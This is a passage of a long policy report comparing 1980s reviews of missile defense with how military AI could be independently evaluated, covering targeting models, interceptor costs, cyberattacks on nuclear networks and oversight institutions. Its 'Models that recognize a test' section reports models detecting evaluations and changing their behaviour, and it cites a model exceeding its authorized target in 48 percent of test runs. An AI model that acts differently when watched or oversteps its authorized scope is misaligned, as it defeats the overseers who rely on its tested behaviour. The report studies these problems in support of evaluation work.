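They then tested it on computer-generated images of a destroyer at sea. The score fell to 0.45 across all angles and to 0.34 for views like those from a satellite. From above, the model found only 18 percent of the components, although 92 percent of its detections were correct. The scene contained no other ships, so the 92 percent figure does not measure how often the model would mistake a freighter for a destroyer.

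The replication is good evidence that the dataset alone would not produce a useful targeting system, but much weaker evidence about the Chinese navy, which may have better images and different models. Gupta and colleagues thought no military was likely to use the model as it stood, but that adding a small number of real images could make it powerful. They published their code, so other researchers can check the result or repeat the test with a newer model.

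### Missile defense at a tenth of the price

A disarming strike would be easier if the attacker could intercept the few missiles that survived. By Pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 long-range interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each warhead gives a

1 − 0.45⁴ ≈ 96 percent

chance of stopping it, if the interceptors fail independently. But 44 interceptors could then engage only 11 warheads, and a single submarine can carry many more.

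Pimpale proposes adding about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. They would cost $2.2 trillion at $22 million each, the price the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) assumed for its version of Golden Dome. If AI cut that price by 90%, the United States could afford them, since they would cost $220 billion, or about $44 billion a year over a five-year lifespan.

Pimpale bases his forecast of much lower prices partly on the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. Research and administration, which AI might largely automate, make up about half to two thirds of their spending. Production accounts for the remaining 31 to 51 percent. Eliminating research and administration entirely would therefore make their products only two to three times cheaper. To reach a factor of ten, production costs would also have to fall by a factor of three to five. Pimpale argues that production costs could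 fall substantially, because they include engineering work and the price of components includes their suppliers' research. For example, a device that satellites use to work out their orientation can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Large savings are plausible for some components, but that doesn't establish a tenfold reduction for a whole weapon.

Pimpale illustrates the effect of cheaper interceptors on an arms race with an example in which a missile costs $1 million and the price of an interceptor falls from $10 million to $100,000. This is a hundredfold drop, whereas he forecasts a tenfold one. The comparison also leaves out the interceptors that are over the wrong part of the earth. CBO's design needs 780 interceptors in orbit for each additional missile launched at the same time, to keep two within reach of it. At $100,000 each, they would cost $78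 million, compared with $1 million for the missile.

By the same ratio, 100,000 interceptors could engage about 128 missiles launched together. That might be enough against the remains of a badly damaged arsenal, as Pimpale intends, but not against an intact one. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online analysis, adds that a rival could use stealth bombers, torpedoes against coastal cities, or nuclear weapons smuggled into the country in advance.

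### Breaking into nuclear command networks

Nuclear command networks have had serious flaws. Fetter and Sankaran report that in the 1990s the Pentagon discovered an electronic back door that an intruder could have used to send launch orders to American missile submarines. AI is now good at finding and exploiting such flaws in other software, but it is hard to know how much this would help someone attack a nuclear network.

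The best-known example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 along with a programme to secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding a flaw from building an exploit, which is a working way to use the flaw. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measured exploits, into one index and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. Some skeptics saw little improvement over a rival model because they looked at scores for an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

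The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organizations in May were 262 percent above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered users up to $100 million in credits, so the increase may have come partly from more searching. In curl, a widely used program that developers had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too.

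This review is a good check on Anthropic's claims because it showed which one the evidence supported, though it had to rely partly on results published by AI companies, including Anthropic. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, provides separate measurements and also found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. However, the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

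Fetter and Sankaran doubt that cyberattacks would tempt a country into a first strike, although a country that had already decided to strike might try them. The attacker would have to break into a secret network that its owner may change at any time, and the attack would have to work at the chosen moment. Rehearsing the attack realistically might reveal the flaw it exploits to the owner, who could then fix it. Pimpale also thinks it unlikely that an attacker could take over a warning system outright. He expects AI to help attackers confuse or delay such a system instead.

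Defenders can use the same AI tools to find and repair flaws. They can also send messages through hundreds of small satellites instead of a few large ones, so disabling one matters less.

### Less time to decide

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Nazir and Imtiaz begin *The Algorithm and the Bomb* with Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, who correctly judged the report a false alarm. Real nuclear attacks are so rare that most alarms from even a very accurate warning system will be false, as most of the launcher detector's were.

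CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) lists misplaced trust in AI and shorter decision times among the ways AI could increase nuclear risks. In November 2024, presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in launching nuclear weapons (Shanahan, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, 2025). But a person can make the final decision and still rely on AI for almost everything they know about an attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* predicts that the United States will use AI first in warning sensors and tools that help people make decisions.

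A missile's flight time limits how long leaders have to respond, and it could be as little as ten minutes for a missile fired from a nearby submarine. If AI cuts the time needed to analyze a warning from five minutes to one, leaders gain four minutes to check it or call the other side. They lose that benefit if the military uses the four minutes to prepare an earlier launch. Faster analysis could make a crisis safer or more dangerous, depending on how governments use the time. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) warn in *Code, Command, and Conflict* that relying too heavily on AI for decisions could leave less room for diplomacy.

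ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control, discusses why AI systems are more "trigger-happy" than people in war games. This tendency is a good reason not to let AI choose a response, but war games do not show how leaders would use AI advice in a real crisis.

### A decisive lead

In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". Pimpale's version of this idea is more specific. Its strength is that the attacker need not do any one task perfectly. For example, if a rival has 1,000 warheads, a first strike destroys 95 percent of them, and missile defenses stop 90 percent of the rest, five warheads would get through.

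Five warheads is far fewer than 1,000, but it might still be enough to deter an attack, as Carter's estimate of deaths in American cities suggests. The result also depends heavily on the share of warheads the strike destroys. If it destroys only 80 percent, 20 warheads get through, and probably more if the larger number of surviving warheads overwhelms the defense.

Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead could build what it needed in two to five years. In that time its rival could build more missiles, put more submarines to sea, sabotage the leader's AI projects or seek a treaty. He thinks the leader could respond to new countermeasures faster and would have little reason to sign a treaty. But he acknowledges that AI research eventually has to wait for physical experiments, and that factories depend on practical knowledge that may be hard to automate. The claim of a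 decisive lead therefore depends on guesses about how quickly both countries would act, even if AI improves as fast as Pimpale expects.

### When the belief is wrong

A country can frighten its rivals without a working system. Pimpale warns that once governments believe AI threatens their deterrent, they might build more missiles, shorten their decision times and rely more on launching before an attack lands. Fetter and Sankaran similarly argue that leaders who wrongly think a cyberattack has breached their command network might take dangerous countermeasures.

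Governments are likely to misjudge each other's military AI because outsiders can't easily measure secret systems. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that policymakers who lack good information may overestimate AI weapons to avoid investing too little. Carter had expected governments to overrate each other's missile defenses in the same way.

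A system's owner can also misjudge how well it works. A commander who believed the Air Force detector's claimed success rate of 90 percent would expect to miss 10 of 100 launchers. At the detector's actual rate of 25 percent, the commander would miss 75, which could then be used to retaliate.

Exaggeration can also be deliberate, as in the Pentagon's plan to fake hits in its early interception tests. A similar bluff about AI, meant to deter an attack, could lead a rival to put its missiles on higher alert, which would make the next false alarm more dangerous for both countries.

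## What made the missile-defense reviews credible, and what differs for AI

Governments would misjudge AI less often if they had reviews that both supporters and critics of a system could believe. None of the SDI reviews convinced everyone, but some were much harder to attack than others. The table compares six of them, with GAO's audits of the X-ray laser and the interception test sharing one column.

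| | Carter's paper, 1984 | Union of Concerned Scientists, 1984 | Eastport group, 1985 | APS, 1987 | OTA, 1988 | GAO, 1988 and 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Congress, through OTA | The group itself | SDIO | Two foundations and the APS | Congress | Congress |
| Who chose the members | OTA hired Carter | The group itself | SDIO | The APS | OTA | GAO used its own auditors |
| Access to secrets | Full | Worked from public information | Contractors' designs | Secret briefings and laboratory visits | Classified evidence | Laboratory files and test data |
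| Control of the text | Carter and OTA, without formal clearance | The panel | The group | The panel, after government cuts | OTA, but the Pentagon withheld three chapters | GAO, without the secret figures |
| Scope | Beam weapons and the goals of missile defense | Total defense of the country | Battle-management computing | Beam weapons only | Technology, software and survival under attack | What officials heard about the laser, and whether the Army rigged a test |
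| Time taken | About a year | At most a year | About six months | 41 months from approval to release | Under two years, plus eight months for the public version | Published years after the events |
| Mistakes found | Small slips in arithmetic | Satellite count eight times too high, accelerator far too heavy | None shown, but nobody could check one key estimate | Laser gap of 100 instead of 20, electricity five times too high | None shown | Left the boldest claim out of its comparison |
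| Effect | Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw it | Critics lost credibility over the satellite count | Supporters adopted its case for looser coordination | SDIO planned to use it as a benchmark | Put the risk of software failure before Congress | Cleared the Army of rigging the test, but revealed a deception plan |

The bottom row is the least certain. Congress cut SDI's budget for several reasons, and nobody can say how much any one review contributed.

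### What a credible review needs

Reviewers should have nothing to gain from the answer. Many members of the Fletcher team came from laboratories and companies that would compete for SDI's money, so readers could not tell how much of the team's optimism came from the evidence. Who pays the reviewers seems to matter less. The Eastport group severely criticized SDIO's contractors even though SDIO paid the group. However, SDIO had also picked its members, and the most sceptical of them, Parnas, had resigned.

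Reviewers also need to see the evidence. Physics Today pointed out that if the APS panel had refused secret briefings, critics could have said it lacked essential knowledge. CBO had no briefings when it estimated the cost of Golden Dome, and the programme's director dismissed the estimate as describing a different system.

Access is of little use if reviewers cannot publish their conclusions. Woodruff's corrections on the X-ray laser stayed in his files. Something similar happened with Safeguard, the earlier American missile defense. In June 1970, the Pentagon's research chief, John Foster, told senators that a confidential panel had found that Safeguard would do what the Pentagon wanted. Two panel members denied this. The Pentagon released the report in July, and in it the panel wrote that a more cost-effective defense of missile silos was possible.

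The scope of a review should match the decision it is meant to inform. The APS panel studied only beam weapons because officials asked it to, and by the time it published, the Pentagon was planning to deploy interceptors instead. The society's Council gave advice on deployment, which the panel had not studied, and Lowell Wood of Livermore attacked the Council for doing so without a technical study of its own.

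Someone who would prefer a different answer should check a review's numbers before publication. Outside scientists pointed out mistakes in the Union of Concerned Scientists' study and the APS report within weeks of publication. If they had read the drafts, the wrong numbers might not have been published. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) came closest to this kind of checking in 1988. Its staff drew on more than 30 organizations, including SDIO and its main contractors, and held workshops on software and likely Soviet responses. SDIO commented on the final drafts, but OTA kept sole responsibility for the text. Critics disputed OTA's judgment about the software but did not find an error comparable to those in the other two studies.

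### Whether a reviewer's opinions matter

Wood also argued that the APS study could not be objective because some of the people involved opposed SDI or had privately expressed doubts. That standard would also have ruled out Wood as a reviewer, since he had promoted the X-ray laser to the director of the CIA. Most people who understood these weapons had worked on them or had already formed an opinion.

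The reply to Wood is that anyone can check a published calculation, whoever made it. Both sides did this in the 1980s. Supporters of SDI showed that the Union of Concerned Scientists had counted far too many satellites, and Carter used High Frontier's own figures to show that its interceptors would arrive too late. Canavan, who told Physics Today "I think of myself as a reviewer", caught conflicting laser figures in the APS report, and the panel corrected them regardless of his politics.

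However, this reply covers only calculations. Nobody could check the APS panel's ten-year timetable or OTA's "significant probability" of software failure in the same way, because both were judgments. Opinions can also influence which assumptions a reviewer chooses. Canavan and the APS panel agreed on the equations for an excimer laser but came up with 6 megawatts and 1,000 megawatts. Most critics also cannot check a calculation based on secret data, such as the brightness of the X-ray laser.

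For questions of judgment, a panel of experts with opposing views is probably better than a search for experts with no views. OTA's 1988 advisory panel included both Parnas and Gerold Yonas, SDIO's former chief scientist. Agreement from the other side is also useful evidence. Yonas had strong reason to defend SDI, yet he called the APS report "the most useful balance sheet" for directed-energy defenses.

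### What counts as good enough

The APS panel could say that chemical lasers needed about 20 times more power because the requirement followed from the number of missiles, their hardness, the distance and the time available. Critics changed these inputs and got a different factor, but they were disputing the same quantity.

Military AI often lacks an agreed requirement. For example, there is no public standard for judging whether Maven's 60 percent accuracy in the Army's tests is good enough, which depends on where and how the military uses the software. A commander might require that at least 95 percent of the vehicles it marks as rocket launchers are launchers, and that it finds 60 percent of all the launchers present.

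- In an area with 100 launchers and 10,000 civilian trucks, it finds 60 launchers and may wrongly mark only three trucks.
- In an area with 1,000 launchers and the same number of trucks, it finds 600 and may wrongly mark 31.

If the software wrongly marks one truck in 100, it makes 100 false alarms in each area. That is about 30 times the acceptable number in the first area and three times the acceptable number in the second.

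Reviewers can sometimes state the gap for AI as a factor too, but only after someone has specified the task, the setting and the acceptable error. Engineers cannot calculate the 95 percent figure because it is partly a moral choice about the risk to civilians. Carter had a milder form of this problem. SDI had no clear goal, so he chose his own definition of a near-perfect defense and stated it. Reviewers of military AI could do the same if the Pentagon doesn't give them a standard.

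### Why a finding of "not yet" needs a date

SDIO called the APS report on lasers a "snapshot in time". This criticism was weak, because seven months of progress had not changed any of the report's main conclusions, but it would often be fair for a study of AI.

Epoch AI, the research group that also reviewed Mythos Preview, introduced FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the problems, typically turning several weeks of research into one problem whose answer a computer can check. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, puts the best score at launch at about 5 percent. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives 6.3 percent, a difference of less than one problem. The table adds intermediate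 scores from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model | Score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | About 5 percent | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13 percent | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38 percent | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83 percent | Revised |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2 percent | Revised |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6 percent | Revised |

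Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43 problems, two of which are public and not scored, so Astra's 97.6 percent is 40 out of 41. Astra also solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch AI once wrote that some of these problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

The first and last scores are not strictly comparable. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven, after OpenAI found more errors than expected. But even if all 19 of those problems originally had wrong answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62 percent, so the errors cannot explain a score of 5 percent.

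The test also had a conflict of interest that would have caused trouble in the 1980s. OpenAI paid for it and had exclusive access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original version, along with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20 from OpenAI, so it could check whether access helped. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI had seen and 55 percent of those it had not. The difference was not statistically significant and is not direct evidence about Astra, but there was no sign of an unfair advantage. When a supplier helps pay for a test of military AI, reviewers could likewise withhold some of the problems and compare the scores.

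Tier 4 went from almost unsolved to almost solved in 14 months. If a panel on the APS study's 41-month schedule had tested the best model of July 2025 and concluded that AI could not do research-level mathematics, its finding would have been out of date long before it was published.

Reviewers who conclude "not yet" should therefore state the date, the model version and the test conditions, and say when the test will be repeated. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) gave readers a similar date and condition for revisiting its conclusion. It said that, with more money, SDI might determine by the mid-to-late 1990s whether beam weapons could be ready for deployment between 2005 and 2015. OTA also thought that late comments from the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization had kept the public version of its report reasonably up to date despite the long delay.

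Sceptical forecasts about AI, such as Epoch AI's remark about decades, have often proved wrong, so reviewers should be especially careful about saying that AI will never do something. But success at mathematics doesn't show that a model can find missile launchers, because mathematics problems have fixed answers and nobody is trying to deceive the model. Astra had also solved only two of 68 problems in another Epoch AI test, based on open questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős. That result dates from September 2026, so it needs a retest too.

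### Private owners and civilian users

The government paid for SDI's research and controlled access to it, so General Abrahamson could arrange for the APS panel to visit restricted laboratories. The Pentagon has less control over a model it licenses from a private company. The company may hold training records, earlier versions and results of internal tests, and it can treat them as trade secrets. A reviewer may therefore need the government's permission to see how the military uses a model and the company's permission to see how engineers built it.

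Companies do publish some of their own results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did. This is useful evidence, but OpenAI designed the test, ran it and sells the model that did best. To repeat the test, an outsider would need access to it and to both models.

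The supplier may also sell much the same model to the public. SDI's critics could not buy an X-ray laser to test, but a mathematician without a clearance can give a commercial model a hard problem.

The results may not carry over to military use, because the military can give the model secret data, different instructions and different software. These details can matter a great deal. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the model Astra scored 62.7 percent on a benchmark of abstract reasoning with the standard software that the benchmark's operator uses to connect models to the test, and 99.9 percent with another setup. To find out how well Maven works, evaluators therefore have to test Maven itself, with its users, as well as the language model inside it.

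Shared use also makes publication more difficult. Publishing a flaw in a widely used model could help criminals attack hospitals or banks, whereas a flaw in a laser concerned only one weapon. This risk is a good reason to delay publishing some technical details until the company has fixed the flaw. It also gives companies an excuse to withhold more than they need to, much as the Pentagon withheld OTA's chapters.

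### Models that recognize a test

Unlike a laser, a language model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96 percent of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技.

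A model can recognize a test without changing what it does. Anthropic looked for signs inside Mythos 5.2 that awareness of a test had affected a concrete choice, and found them in 43 percent of the transcripts from one set of audits. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. But in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

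It is not obvious whether a model will behave better or worse in a test than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen's OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did make a significant difference, and correct and incorrect explanations moved the results in opposite directions.

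Reviewers therefore cannot assume that a model is more dangerous in use than in a test, or subtract a fixed amount from its score. They need to compare test results with records of real use, which would usually be secret for a military system. The problem mainly concerns language models and the agents built from them. It is much less likely to affect an image detector that only draws boxes around trucks.

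### Which lessons still apply

Carter's method is the hardest to transfer to AI. His formulas could be used to calculate the limits of even a secret laser, but nobody has similar formulas for next year's AI model. Outsiders assessing AI therefore depend more on access than Carter's readers did. Physics can still help test many claims about AI and nuclear deterrence, such as those about finding submarines or intercepting missiles from orbit.

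The requirements for reviewers apply to AI almost unchanged. A company that judges its own model has the same conflict of interest that Livermore had over its X-ray laser, and a cleared expert who cannot publish is as easy to ignore as Woodruff was. Published calculations, mixed panels and prompt corrections would be as useful for AI as they were for SDI. A high benchmark score is still only evidence about a component and doesn't show how a whole system would perform in its first battle.

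Reviews of military AI would need a different schedule. The APS could study beam weapons once and expect its main conclusion to hold for years. Reviewers of military AI would have to repeat their tests after each important update and publish the old result beside the new one, so they would need continuing access. Reviewers who need an office's or a company's cooperation year after year may hesitate to offend it, a risk the APS panel largely avoided by doing a single study. They would therefore need funding and access that the office or company cannot withdraw after a bad report.

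## Institutions that could review military AI claims

Kane and Chaudhry found that the Pentagon cannot independently evaluate generative AI on the scale it needs. Other institutions would therefore have to do some of the evaluation. Each institution's potential contribution depends on what its reviewers can see, who pays and appoints them, whether they understand both AI and weapons, how fast they work, what they may publish, and whether anyone has to respond to their findings.

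### Reopening the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress closed OTA in 1995. Republicans had won both chambers the previous November, and under Speaker Newt Gingrich they cut Congress's own staff and budget. They argued mainly that OTA duplicated other people's work, and that GAO, the Congressional Research Service, the National Academies and universities could assess technology if Congress asked. Other critics complained that OTA gave the public too little say and dealt with ethical and social questions unevenly.

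The SDI reviews give little support to the charge of duplication. The APS panel barely covered battle-management software, and GAO did not try to judge whether the X-ray laser could become a weapon. Without OTA, Congress's only thorough study of the software would have been the one SDIO had paid for.

Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the law that created it, so an appropriation would be enough to reopen it. Members have tried several times to secure one. *Another Physicist Congressman Attempts to Revive the Office of Technology Assessment* (Ambrose, 2016) describes efforts by two physicists in the House, Rush Holt and then Bill Foster. In December 2015, Foster and 14 colleagues, two of them Republicans, asked Speaker Paul Ryan to restore the money.

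The best chance to revive OTA came in 2019, when the House Appropriations Committee put $6 million for it in a spending bill and a committee on modernizing Congress unanimously backed the idea. Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, thought the prospects were good, according to Bloomberg Government's *Reboot of Capitol Hill's Tech Squad Proposed by Bipartisan Group*. But the final law did not include the money. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million again, and Takano's office later said it planned to reintroduce a bill (Capitol Hill Citizen, 2025).

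Six million dollars would pay for a small office. OTA's budget for fiscal year 1985 was $15.55 million, according to Warner, or roughly $46 million in today's money. OTA completed 15 to 20 assessments a year. At the average cost of those assessments, about $1.5 million each in today's money, $6 million would cover four.

A revived OTA could again put people like Parnas and SDIO's former chief scientist on the same panel, and it would control the text of its own reports. Speed would be a problem, since a full assessment used to take one to two years. Rep. Takano's supporters seem to accept this criticism. The *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*, his office's summary of an earlier bill, lists "quicker turnaround times" among the aims.

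### Government reviewers that already exist

GAO is the most likely successor to OTA. It set up a Science, Technology Assessment and Analytics office in 2019, and its auditors have a legal right to see federal agencies' records. Agencies must also tell Congress what they will do about GAO's recommendations.

Auditors can find out whether the Pentagon tested a system and what the results were, but they are not set up to run the test themselves. Even counting the systems is hard. GAO's February 2022 report listed nearly 700 Pentagon AI projects, but the inventory it relied on left out classified projects and those funded from operating budgets. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) reproduces the figures.

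No law makes GAO's technology office permanent. Two draft bills from July 2026 would strengthen Congress's technical advice. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would write the office into law. The *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create a congressional science and technology adviser, whose office would mainly direct questions to existing experts. Both drafts grew out of concern about biotechnology and still needed sponsors. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee also approved a 49 percent cut to GAO's whole budget, though the cut did not become law.

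The National Academies, private bodies that advise the government under a charter from Congress, can recruit almost any expert in the country. For the 2023 study, the Air Force asked an Academies committee whether its test centre could rigorously test AI. The members compared military and commercial methods and studied how an enemy might corrupt an AI system. They said they knew of no classified Air Force programmes using AI, but that some might exist. Their report therefore reviews testing methods and cannot confirm claims about any secret system.

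The committee's categories affect what testers must examine. It classed Project Maven as an independent system, which people use through a fixed interface, rather than a joint system, in which person and machine have to solve a problem together. Testers of a joint system must also test how the two work together. Maven's users now approve or reject its suggestions at high speed, so testers should probably treat it as a joint system too.

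JASON's members are mostly academics with security clearances, and the group can finish a study in a summer. In a 2017 report for the Pentagon, it warned that engineers had no good way to verify the AI systems then coming into use. But JASON's sponsors choose the questions, usually decide what to release, and can stop funding the group. The Pentagon ended JASON's main contract in 2019, and the National Nuclear Security Administration had to fund the group instead.

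The Defense Science Board had similar expertise and a similar weakness. The Secretary of Defense appoints the Pentagon's advisers and can dismiss them. In 2021, Secretary Lloyd Austin dismissed advisers from most of the Pentagon's advisory boards. In early 2026, the Pentagon merged the Defense Science Board with another board to form a Science, Technology and Innovation Board.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models for the Commerce Department. It can test unreleased models only if companies cooperate voluntarily, and it has no authority over how the Pentagon uses AI models. By August 2026 it had published only draft guidance on automated benchmarks for language models, according to Kane and Chaudhry. CAISI could help check the language model inside a military system, but it would need military partners to check the rest.

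All these reviewers would work faster if the Pentagon had standard tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes a shared collection of tests, run by the Chief Digital and AI Office, and an extra $10 million for testing and research. The tests would give reviewers an agreed requirement to check, but that office also promotes AI adoption, so outsiders should help choose the tests.

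### Professional societies and research centres

A computing society such as the Association for Computing Machinery could copy the APS by choosing its own panel, raising money from foundations and asking for classified briefings. It would have more trouble finding members. Only one of the fifteen APS panelists worked in private industry, but many of the people who know the most about the leading models work for the companies that sell them. Panelists without clearances would also have to wait. Kane and Chaudhry write that a clearance takes most of a year, by which time the company may have replaced the model.

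Federally funded research centres, nonprofit laboratories that work mainly for the government under long contracts, already have staff with security clearances. Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to pay these centres and universities to test military AI. They name MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already do classified evaluations. Staff would compare models with human analysts on secret operational data, attack the models with misleading inputs, and measure how carefully operators check the results. They would repeat the attacks on each new version.

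This is the most practical way to test a system such as Maven. Its weakness is that these centres have limited independence, since they rely on Pentagon contracts much as Livermore relied on the Energy Department. Kane and Chaudhry propose that Congress fund the work, place part of it outside the Pentagon and require reports on the results. Without such a requirement, a critical report could stay in the files, as Woodruff's letters did.

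### Evaluators inside the companies

Some AI companies have recently let outside evaluators work in their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees use company equipment and have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories, but it decides what belongs in them.

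*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked its publication, though it removed nothing. The terms were looser for METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic supplied extensive private data, and METR could tell readers whether the company had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, and its ability to publish that disagreement shows some real independence.

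OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and OpenAI's descriptions, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
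| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, then possibly its monitoring systems | METR sets priorities within the agreed run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch problems such as deception | Six weeks, one public report |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

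Under its agreement, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The APS panel had used a similar workaround for passages that SDIO considered secret. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential.

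OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive, and Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to that level. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge.

None of the four assignments covers how well a model performs in military use, such as whether Maven can tell a rocket launcher from a truck. METR's two reviews for Anthropic dealt with misaligned behavior and with AI that speeds up AI research. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concerns the risk that developers lose control of their models.

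Wider terms of access might not help much, because a company's employees know only part of what the military does with its model. In March 2026, Altman brought up military action in Iran and Venezuela with OpenAI's staff and told them, "You don't get to weigh in on that." Techdirt quotes the remark from a transcript that CNBC reviewed. The remark was about influence rather than access, but the records of which targets were real are on military networks, so employee-like access to OpenAI would not include them.

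The next table compares the American bodies.

| Body | What reviewers can see | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Right to publish | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revived OTA | Secret evidence, if agencies cooperate | Both parties oversee it, but Congress can close it | Broad panels, no laboratory | One to two years | Yes, after a classification review | Nobody |
| GAO | Agency records | Works for Congress | Auditors and some scientists | Months to years | Yes, without secret details | Agencies |
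| National Academies | What the sponsor provides | Own choice of experts, but the sponsor usually pays | Strong | A year or more | Usually | Nobody |
| JASON and the Pentagon's science board | Secret evidence | The sponsor chooses the questions | Strong | Months | The sponsor usually decides | Nobody |
| CAISI | Public models, and others that companies share | Part of the Commerce Department | Strong on models, weaker on weapons | Weeks to months | The government decides | Nobody |
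| Professional society | Whatever officials and companies agree to show | High | Strong, if it can avoid conflicts of interest | Years | Yes, after any classification review | Nobody |
| Federally funded research centre | Secret data and systems | Depends on government contracts | Strong on both | Weeks to months | The sponsor usually decides | The sponsor, if the contract requires it |
| Embedded evaluator | The company's models and records | The company can end the access | Strong on models, weaker on weapons | Weeks to months | Yes, with company redactions | Nobody |

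GAO is the only one of these institutions whose findings normally require an official answer. The Pentagon could ignore findings from most of the others, although a congressional committee that had asked for a study could question officials about it at a hearing.

### Reviews across borders

Soviet scientists published their own study of SDI in 1984. Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, led the committee behind it with Roald Sagdeev, director of the country's space research institute, and Andrei Kokoshin, a specialist on American policy. They concluded, as many American critics had, that the Soviet Union could defeat a space-based defense for a small fraction of the cost of building it.

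The committee relied heavily on American publications, so its agreement with American critics was not strong independent evidence about the physics. It was better evidence of how the Soviet Union might respond, because Velikhov later advised Mikhail Gorbachev. The study also left out the Soviet Union's own research on missile defense and laser weapons, which Soviet censors would hardly have allowed it to review candidly.

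The American and Soviet academies had held private talks on arms control since 1981. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy arranged for scientists to measure the radiation from a nuclear warhead aboard a Soviet cruiser. A joint test of targeting models would be harder to arrange, because each country would learn where the other's model fails.

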